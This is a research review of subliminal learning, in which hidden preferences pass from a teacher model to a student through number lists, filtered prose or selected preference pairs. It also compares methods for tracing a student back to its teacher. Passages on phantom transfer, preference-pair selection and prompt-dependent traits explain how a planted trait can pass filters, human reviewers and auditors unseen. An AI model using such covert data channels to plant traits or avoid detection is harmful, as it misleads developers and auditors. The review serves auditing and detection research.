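Several groups have tried to explain how lists of numbers generated by one language model (the teacher) can pass its preference to another (the student). In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that the main carrier is a steering vector, a direction in a model's internal signal that pushes its behaviour towards a trait. They computed this vector as the average change that a prompt such as "You love cats" makes to the signal. Removing it from the teacher almost eliminated the transfer. When they added it to an unprompted model, the numbers that model generated passed on the preference. The students had learned a similar vector, and cancelling it removed over half of the behaviour.

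In their account, the vector for cats also changes the numbers a model writes, by an accident of its weights. Another copy of the model can reproduce that change by learning the same vector, which also makes it prefer cats. A different model has different accidental links between preferences and numbers. An experiment in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) supports this account. Adding random noise to the weights, and using the same noisy model as both teacher and student, made the transfer stronger, presumably because the noise created more accidental links that teacher and student shared.

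Blank and colleagues tested transfer across models by checking whether a steering vector helped a model predict text. Vectors usually helped a model predict its own outputs, but OLMo's vectors made it worse at predicting number lists from Qwen. This is indirect evidence against transfer between the two, since they did not train an OLMo student on Qwen's numbers.

A separate dispute concerns low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to train an adapter. LoRA leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and learns a correction made from two thin matrices:

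$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the correction can have, and $\alpha$ sets the correction's scale. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of almost 17 million.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that transfer was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when all the weights were fine-tuned. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. One student, trained with Qwen's default system prompt, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with that prompt and in 12.9% when tested without a system prompt. The original model's rate was 8.9%, so an auditor who tested the student without the prompt would have noticed very little.

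Feng and colleagues showed that the result for LoRA came largely from the choice of learning rate and the amount of data. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for all ranks. When Feng and colleagues tuned it separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred a preference most strongly. With about 26,000 number lists from a teacher that had a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 lists, however, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. They suggest that a limited update favours a simple change, such as a general preference for cats, while full fine-tuning on a small dataset can fit the individual lists in other ways.

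Blank and colleagues found transfer only with optimizers such as Adam, which scale the update for each weight separately, but Feng and colleagues also got it with plain gradient descent once they had enough different examples. *Beyond Owls* and these results make it risky to infer from a failed experiment that a trait cannot pass. For example, Blank and colleagues saw no transfer of a preference for frogs or rabbits in Qwen2.5-7B, but Feng and colleagues later transferred both in that model with a rank-1 adapter.

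### Number lists between separately initialized models

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026) is the most systematic test of shared initialization. It used small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, whose developers had released versions with different initializations, data orders or pretraining datasets. The researchers fine-tuned each teacher to prefer an animal, then trained students on filtered lists of numbers that the teacher generated. Control students trained on numbers from the teacher's base model, without that fine-tuning.

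The study measured how much probability each student gave to the target animal when asked for its favourite. It then counted the students that scored higher than every control:

| Base models of teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| **Pythia** | | |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initialization, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
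| Different initialization, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initialization and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| **OLMo** | | |
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same initialization, different dataset | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different initialization, same dataset | 48% | 3.4 |
| Different initialization and dataset | 37% | 2.5 |
| **Other pairs** | | |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

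Transfer was statistically significant in every row, so it does not strictly require a shared initialization, data order, dataset, size or architecture. In the fourth row, chance would rarely have put more than about 2% of students above every control. But the typical effect was small, and the medians exclude students that did not beat every control. Those students were the majority in every row except those for the same model.

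In Pythia, a shared initialization clearly helped transfer, even though the two models were pretrained separately. In OLMo it gave no clear advantage, and models with a common dataset transferred slightly more than models with a common initialization. Zhu and colleagues' weight tests correctly found no match between two OLMo models with the same data and different initializations, yet such pairs showed the most transfer among the OLMo pairs of different models.

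The study also found that the developers of some published Pythia models had accidentally given them the same initial weights, which were supposed to differ. The researchers had to train two new models for the comparison. If they had missed the error, they could have mistaken transfer between models with a shared initialization for transfer between independently initialized ones.

In November 2026 Feng and colleagues reported a similar result for larger models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same one million lists of numbers from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings, while the Llama student did so in a few percent. Before training, Llama had not named it in 1,000 answers. They ran each setting only once, but smaller experiments with two runs showed the same gap.

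Some of that gap may exist because Llama is harder to influence in this way, not because the base models differ. Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, although Blank and colleagues did. Training a Llama student on the same number of lists from a Llama teacher would show how much of the gap comes from the lack of shared weights.

These results are compatible with Cloud and colleagues' failures. An effect of a few percentage points is easy to miss in a handful of runs on sampled answers. Feng and colleagues used 1 million lists, while Nief and colleagues used 10,000. The Pythia and OLMo study trained thousands of students and measured probabilities, which can reveal a change before it shows up in sampled answers. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also made the student worse at ordinary text, so those results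 may exaggerate what would happen in normal use. The OLMo students got hardly any worse at ordinary text.

The signal may also differ between models. The Pythia and OLMo researchers counted how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, then made new lists by drawing every number at random with those frequencies. When teacher and student shared a base model, Pythia students trained on the new lists retained 40% to 92% of the transfer, but OLMo students retained only 5% to 36%. In earlier experiments on larger chat models, shuffling the teacher's numbers across its lists removed most of the effect. An unrelated model might learn more easily from simple frequencies than from patterns specific to one model's weights, though the Pythia and OLMo study did not test this directly.

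### Students that learn from probabilities

A shared base model matters less when students learn from soft labels, which give the teacher's full list of probabilities. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that transfer is expected in this case, and that the puzzle is why sampled tokens are enough to cause it.

In the soft-label experiments in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, every student in the main comparison gave the teacher's favourite animal more probability than its control did, whether or not student and teacher shared an initialization. Sharing a base model did not consistently strengthen the effect. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. In 13 of the 30, the teacher from another model passed on more of the preference than a teacher made from the student's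 own base model.

However, a teacher may give words related to the animal a higher probability even when they don't appear in the text. A teacher with a preference for bears put words related to bears among its ten most likely tokens over 100 times as often as its base model did. When the researchers left animal names out of the training loss, transfer fell sharply. Some transfer remained when the student had the same base model as the teacher, but almost none passed from Pythia's 160-million-parameter model to its 410-million-parameter model. Most of the transfer between different models therefore seems to have come from the animal names, which any student can learn from.

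### Filtered prose and selected answers

Ordinary prose gives a teacher more ways to express a trait than numbers do. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work by Draganov and three co-authors to note that a trait can transfer between different models when the teacher answers a broad range of questions. Their method, phantom transfer, gives the teacher a preference for a target such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism and asks it to follow everyday instructions. Simple rules and a language model given the target then remove any answers that refer to it. The preference still passes to students from other model families.

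At least some of this phantom transfer comes from content that the filter missed and that a person skimming the data could easily miss too. Feng and colleagues listed words that suggest Catholicism without naming it, such as "grace" and "reverence", and found them in about one in 200 answers. A stronger filtering model rejected about half of these answers, but only 2% of the others. When they used this model to filter a new set of answers, students with rank-1 adapters named Catholicism about half as often.

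In a method by Aden-Ali and five co-authors, the teacher does not have to write any of the training text. It starts from existing pairs of answers, each with a preferred answer $r^+$ and a rejected answer $r^-$ to a prompt $p$. For a teacher with probabilities $\pi$ and a system prompt $s$, such as one about loving owls, each pair gets the score

$$w=\log\frac{\pi(r^+\mid p,s)}{\pi(r^-\mid p,s)}-\log\frac{\pi(r^+\mid p)}{\pi(r^-\mid p)}$$

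If the first logarithm is 0.5 and the second is 0.2, the score is 0.3, so the owl prompt makes the teacher favour the preferred answer more strongly. The student trains on the highest-scoring pairs. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* cites this work as another case of a preference passing between model families.

The teacher's influence would be very hard to trace. A weight test could not link the student to a teacher from another model family, and the developer might truthfully record the training text as human-written. The influence lies in which answers were kept, so an investigator would need a record of how the developer selected them.

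### Students with pretraining of their own

The language models in these experiments that were initialized separately from their teachers had already learned language from large human-written datasets. None of the experiments trained a student from random weights on the teacher's data alone. The results therefore apply most directly to a developer who fine-tunes one company's base model on another company's outputs.

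Pretraining seems to give a model the ability both to pass on a preference and to acquire one. The Pythia experiments used checkpoints from different points in pretraining as teachers and students. With soft labels, students from step 2,000 acquired almost nothing from well-trained teachers, while students from step 4,000 onwards acquired the preference. Teachers from step 2,000 could already influence later students. With number lists, transfer stayed weak for much longer and then rose sharply.

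A student with random weights has no link between numbers and animals, so it would probably not learn a preference for an animal from number lists alone. It would not even learn the words needed to express that preference. But a student trained from scratch on a large body of the teacher's prose would learn both language and any associations the teacher had put into the text. No one has tested whether a trait that readers cannot detect would pass to the student this way.

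The checkpoints also show that one failed experiment is weak evidence about other pairs. A model can be a good teacher but a poor student. For instance, the 160-million-parameter Pythia model passed its preference for bears to all the larger Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them.

### What a weight match predicts

For number lists, weight ancestry is still a good guide to where large effects are likely. A weight test that can recognise ordinary fine-tunes should also have little trouble with the student, because simple preferences transfer most easily through low-rank training, which leaves the student close to its base model.

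A negative result from a weight test makes it less likely that number lists passed on a strong hidden trait, but it does not rule out a weak one. The result is much weaker evidence if the student learned from probabilities or prose, because these can carry traits between unrelated models. An auditor therefore needs to know what kind of data the student received before drawing conclusions about hidden traits from the test.

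A positive result is also an unspecific warning. Two fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B will match whether or not one was trained on the other's outputs, and the match does not show which traits, if any, passed between them. Thousands of models are built on the same few bases, so an auditor could not investigate every match.

Weights may be more useful for finding the trait itself. Amjith and colleagues' weight lens method, which examines a single trained student, identified the subliminal trait in nearly every student they tested. Some of those traits had not appeared in the images the students helped generate. An auditor could use this kind of method to detect a hidden preference without access to the teacher, but could not use it to determine which model the preference came from.

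## Tests that compare behaviour instead of weights

To find the teacher of a student that has its own starting weights, an auditor has to compare what the two models do. Researchers have compared models' outputs and internal activity, and have marked a teacher's outputs so that students pick up the mark. Some of these tests can detect a student with its own starting weights, but they need a list of candidate teachers or advance preparation. Most can also mistake two models with similar training data for a teacher and its student.

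### Choosing the likeliest teacher from a list

Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, worked with image models. They assume that the auditor has the student's weights and can query several candidate teachers, but has neither the teachers' weights nor any training data. For image classifiers, their method has three steps:

1. Train a generator, a network that turns random noise into images, until the student classifies its images confidently. The images must also produce internal signals with the averages and variances that the student stored during training, which keeps them similar to its training images.
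2. Give the images to the student and every candidate, and compare the probabilities they assign to each class.
3. Name the candidate with the highest score.

For $N$ images $x_n$, student $g$ and candidate $f_k$, the simpler of their two scores is

$$S_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(g(x_n)\,\Vert\,f_k(x_n)\big)+\epsilon}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the student gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.3. A candidate that gives 0.6 and 0.4 gets about 46 points for this image, while one that gives 0.3 and 0.7 gets about 3. The second score rotates one model's whole set of outputs to fit the other's as closely as possible, then averages the cosines.

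Shi and colleagues trained four teachers with different architectures on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and distilled each into students of all four architectures. With 100 generated images, the first score identified the teacher of 87% of the students and the second 89%, compared with 25% for guessing. On ImageNet, with three candidate teachers, the figures were 75% and 79%. Averaged over different numbers of images, accuracy was 83% on CIFAR-10, compared with 52% for the best alternative, and 67% on ImageNet, compared with 39%. The paper's headline gains of 59.6% and 71.2% are relative to the best alternative's accuracy.

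This is good evidence that a teacher can leave a recognisable trace in a student's outputs. All four CIFAR-10 teachers learned from the same dataset, so shared data can't explain why a student resembles one of them more than the others. Architecture can't explain it either, because always picking the candidate with the student's architecture would be right only 25% of the time.

However, the list of candidates always included the true teacher, and the method always picks a candidate, so it would also assign a teacher to a model that never had one. Shi and colleagues tried a yes-or-no version on ten public text-to-image models, pairing each with its real teacher and two wrong ones. Accuracy peaked at 86%, while answering "no" every time would have scored 67%. At least three of the ten models were pruned copies of their teachers, so inherited weights may have made the teachers easier to identify.

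The method also requires the teacher's outputs to carry enough weight in the student's training. The student classifiers learned partly from correct labels and partly from the teacher's outputs. When the teacher's share of the loss was below one half, a student could be as far from its teacher as from an independently trained model, and the method failed. Thakur and Khoury's small language models, whose loss gave the teacher exactly half the weight, would have been borderline cases. Shi and colleagues leave language models to future work.

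### Routing habits in mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router chooses which of the MLPs, called experts, process each token. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Leave It to the Experts*, propose that a student model picks up its teacher's routing patterns along with its answers. They measure how often each expert handles each subject and how often each pair of experts processes the same input. Experts are numbered arbitrarily, so the researchers match the two models' experts before computing the distance between their routing patterns.

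Many models have no experts or have private weights. To test such a model, Li and colleagues collect its answers to 280 prompts and fine-tune Moonlight, a public mixture-of-experts model, on those answers. They then measure the routing of the fine-tuned Moonlight as a proxy.

They trained small OLMoE models on nine datasets of code, mathematics, science and riddles, once with distillation from a teacher, DeepSeek-R1, and once without. The test was to identify which model in each pair had learned from R1. With a proxy for R1 only, the method was right for eight of the nine pairs, or 89%. They report 94% because they average the accuracies for four subjects of unequal size. With proxies for both teacher and student, the method was right for all nine pairs.

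Guessing would get at least eight of the nine pairs right only about 2% of the time. Inherited weights can't explain the result, because R1 is a completely different model with almost 100 times as many parameters. But a text-only classifier based on *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* got seven right, and nine pairs are too few to show that routing works better.

The experiment also had only one teacher. A student of another model that writes long passages of reasoning might have looked just as close to R1. When proxies stand in for both models, the test compares two copies of Moonlight trained on different text. Any difference in their routing comes from that text, so the result does not show that Li and colleagues' students had acquired R1's internal habits.

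### Family trees built from answers

According to *LLM DNA* (2025), PhyloLM gives models the same prompts and compares their distributions of output tokens using Nei's genetic distance, which biologists use to compare gene frequencies in populations. If two models split text into tokens differently, PhyloLM compares the first four characters instead.

The method in *LLM DNA* compares whole answers. It gives each model $f$ 600 prompts and uses a separate embedding model, $\phi$, to turn each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. It then joins the vectors and multiplies them by a random matrix $A$, which reduces them to 128 numbers:

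$$\tau_f=A\,[\phi(f(x_1)),\dots,\phi(f(x_{600}))]$$

A random projection of this kind approximately preserves the distances between models. An algorithm called neighbour joining then builds a tree from these distances, merging models step by step to keep the total branch length small.

The study covered 305 models. It took 83 pairs that Hugging Face records as related and 83 random pairs labelled as unrelated, then trained a classifier on 80% of these pairs. On the rest, the classifier was 92% to 93% accurate, depending on the embedding model, compared with 74% for PhyloLM.

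These figures don't measure whether the method can find a teacher. Hugging Face records only weight ancestry, so training one model on another's outputs did not make the two count as related. The study's example of distillation is a group of Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's text. The method placed them near other Qwen models, which *LLM DNA* presents as confirmation that fine-tunes resemble their base. In this case, comparing behaviour pointed to the source of the weights, as the weight tests do. The study did not test whether the method links a student to a teacher from another family.

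The theory behind the method does not distinguish descent from resemblance either. *LLM DNA* defines one model as evolved from another if the distance between their behaviour is below a threshold, so any two models that behave alike count as evolved from each other, whatever their history.

This matters when the method reports relationships that nobody has documented. *LLM DNA* attributes many of its apparent false positives to gaps in Hugging Face's records. That is plausible for two Qwen models, but less so for Falcon-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which come from different organisations. The tree also puts Orca 2 next to Vicuna v1.1. *LLM DNA* interprets this as shared lineage, although the two models' base models were pretrained separately. Their common link to OpenAI's models might explain the resemblance, but the base models might also behave alike.

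Even with perfect distances, a tree could not represent these histories properly, because it gives each model a single line of ancestors, while a Qwen model trained on R1's answers descends from both Qwen and R1.

### Comparing activity inside the models

An auditor who has both models' weights can also compare their internal activity. *ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, REEF, which gives two models the same questions, records each layer's internal signal at the last token, and averages CKA over the layers. The paper's own method uses 60 pairs of prompts that differ by one word, such as "never" and "always", and compares how each model's attention changes within a pair.

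The closest test of REEF and AttnDiff on distillation from another model family used FuseLLM, a version of Llama 2 trained further to match probabilities combined from several models. One of these was MPT, which shares no weights with Llama 2. The weight cosine between FuseLLM and MPT was 0.000, but REEF gave the pair 0.620 and AttnDiff gave it 0.785. These higher scores do not necessarily mean that both methods detected the teacher.

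The other scores in the paper rule out that conclusion for REEF. CKA is a cosine, and if two vectors have a cosine of 0.9996, their cosines with any third vector differ by less than 0.03. FuseLLM's REEF score with Llama 2 is 0.9996, so on the same questions Llama 2 must score between about 0.59 and 0.65 against MPT, even though Llama 2 was not trained on MPT's outputs.

For AttnDiff, the same reasoning implies that Llama 2 should score at least 0.70 against MPT, but Zhang and colleagues report 0.219 elsewhere. The scores can't all come from the same prompts and model versions. The FuseLLM comparison may have used fewer prompts, which could explain the discrepancy because they found that unrelated models score much higher with 15 pairs or fewer. Their experiments on models distilled from R1 compare each student only with its base model, so they don't settle the question.

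### Similar behaviour without descent

Models can behave alike because they learned from the same human-written text, because their developers trained them for the same tasks, or because good models converge on the same answers. They can also behave differently even when they are closely related. Zhu and colleagues measured how far eight models' next-token probabilities diverged from those of Llama-2-7B. More negative values mean greater similarity.

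| Model | Weights from Llama 2? | Divergence from Llama 2 (log) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | No | −11.10 |
| Vicuna v1.5 | Yes | −10.87 |
| Amber | No | −10.69 |
| CodeLlama | Yes | −10.62 |
| Vicuna v1.1 | No | −10.40 |
| Orca 2 | Yes | −10.34 |
| Llemma | Yes | −10.24 |
| OpenLLaMA | No | −8.38 |

CodeLlama was further from its parent, Llama 2, than the original Llama and Amber were, although those two were initialized independently. Extensive training on code had changed CodeLlama's predictions. In the 16 possible pairings of a descendant with an independent model, the descendant was closer to Llama 2 in only seven, which gives an AUROC of 0.44, slightly worse than chance.

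The opposite problem is that two models can have similar outputs without any descent between them. At four points in training, the divergence between Zhu and colleagues' two separately initialized OLMo models was between −11.81 and −11.03, so they were closer to each other than Llama 2 was to any of its four descendants. The comparison is rough because the OLMo models had little training.

*LLM DNA* reports that its method separates four relatives of Llama 2 from four independent models in Zhu and colleagues' study. This is weak evidence, because the separation apparently relies on a flexible boundary fitted to the same eight models it was meant to separate.

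### Marks that students inherit

A developer can largely avoid the problem of shared data by putting an arbitrary pattern into the teacher's outputs. At each step, a red-and-green-list watermark uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into red and green tokens, then slightly raises the probability of the green ones. Readers are unlikely to notice, but a student trained on enough of the text learns some of the preference for green tokens.

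To test a suspect, the developer has it write text and counts the green tokens. Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step and 560 of 1,000 tokens turn out to be green. The excess, in standard deviations, is

$$z=\frac{560-500}{\sqrt{1000\times0.5\times0.5}}\approx3.8$$

which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. The formula treats tokens as independent, so the developer must not count repeated phrases as separate evidence.

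A stronger mark is easier to detect but moves the text further from what the teacher would normally write. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) improves this trade-off by using a proxy model to choose tokens that should strengthen the mark in a future student. The experiments used different models as teacher and proxy, since a developer won't know which student model someone will train. The researchers then fine-tuned students on the marked outputs using LoRA. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, the new method produced stronger statistical evidence than red-and-green lists at the same output quality.

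These students were not trained from scratch. But the mark passes through text and does not depend on shared weights, so a student trained from scratch on enough marked text should pick it up too.

Because the key is random, overlap in human-written data should not make an unrelated model produce green tokens more often. A positive result is therefore much more specific evidence than ordinary similarity. It still can't show who collected the outputs or why, because a model could pick up the mark from answers that users posted online or from another student of the same teacher. The developer must also add the mark before anyone collects the outputs, so this test cannot settle disputes about unmarked text.

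### What each kind of test requires

| Test | Weights needed | Queries needed | Advance marking? | What it can detect | Typical false positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight comparison | Both models | None, or sample inputs for some tests | No | Weight ancestry | Models with a similar training recipe, for coarse measures such as layer-wise standard deviations |
| Activation comparison (REEF, AttnDiff) | Both models | Same prompts to both | No | Mainly weight ancestry | Separately trained models with similar internal signals |
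| Teacher selection (Shi and colleagues) | Student only | Generated images to student and candidates | No | The likeliest teacher on a list | The closest candidate, when the real teacher isn't listed |
| Expert routing (Li and colleagues) | None if both have proxies | Same prompts to both | No | Which of two students learned from a given teacher | A student of a similar teacher |
| Output-based trees (PhyloLM, *LLM DNA*) | None | Same prompts to every model | No | Similar behaviour, whatever its cause | Models with similar training data |
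| Inherited marks | None | Prompts to the suspect | Yes | Direct or indirect training on marked outputs | Chance; accidental exposure can also look like deliberate distillation |

### A positive behavioural test and a negative weight test

When a suspect model behaves like model A but a reliable weight test finds no match, the main remaining explanations are descent through generated data and shared training data. The behavioural result is stronger evidence of descent if models with no connection to A rarely test positive.

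In the earlier example with Bayes' theorem, a negative weight test left a 42.7% chance that the suspect was a fresh student of A, a 56.9% chance of no connection, and a 0.45% chance of inherited weights. Suppose a behavioural test is positive for 90% of A's students and weight descendants, and the suspect tests positive. If 5% of unconnected models also test positive, the probability that the suspect is a student of A rises to 92%. If 40% of them do, because they learned from much the same text as A, the probability rises only to 62%.

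The auditor should therefore measure the false-positive rate on models with comparable training data. Randomly chosen pairs usually make a test look better than it is. When *LLM DNA* restricted its comparison to models that use the Qwen2 tokenizer, which are more alike, its best accuracy fell from 93% to 87%.

Even if the connection is real, model A might have learned from the suspect, or both might have learned from a third model. Release dates can rule out some of these possibilities, and access records can support others.

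### Control models

To separate a teacher's influence from common data, researchers need models that differ from the suspect in one respect at a time. For a student that started from an existing base model, the most useful comparisons are with

- the base model before distillation, which shows how much of the resemblance was already there;
- a copy of the base model trained on human-written answers to the same prompts, which shows the effect of the subject matter;
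- a copy trained on another teacher's answers to those prompts, which shows whether the resemblance is specific to A.

If the suspect resembles A much more than all of these do, A's outputs are the best explanation. The researchers should repeat the training with several random seeds to see how much the scores vary by chance. The FuseLLM comparison shows why the first control matters, since Llama 2's similarity to MPT accounts for nearly all of FuseLLM's REEF score. Li and colleagues compared their distilled students with undistilled ones, but not with students of a different teacher. Tang and Yen's experiment on attitudes to harm, which used two versions of one model as teachers, came closer to the full design.

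A fresh student has no pretrained base model to compare it with, so its control would be another model with its own initialization, trained on the same human-written data but not on A's outputs. For a large language model, training that control could cost as much as training the student did.

Outside auditors can rarely afford this or obtain the data, so they use existing models as rough controls. Models released before A can't have learned from it, and earlier models from the suspect's developer provide a baseline. The change in style between Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K3, for example, is better evidence of Claude's influence than K3's style alone. But Moonshot may have changed other parts of the training data at the same time.
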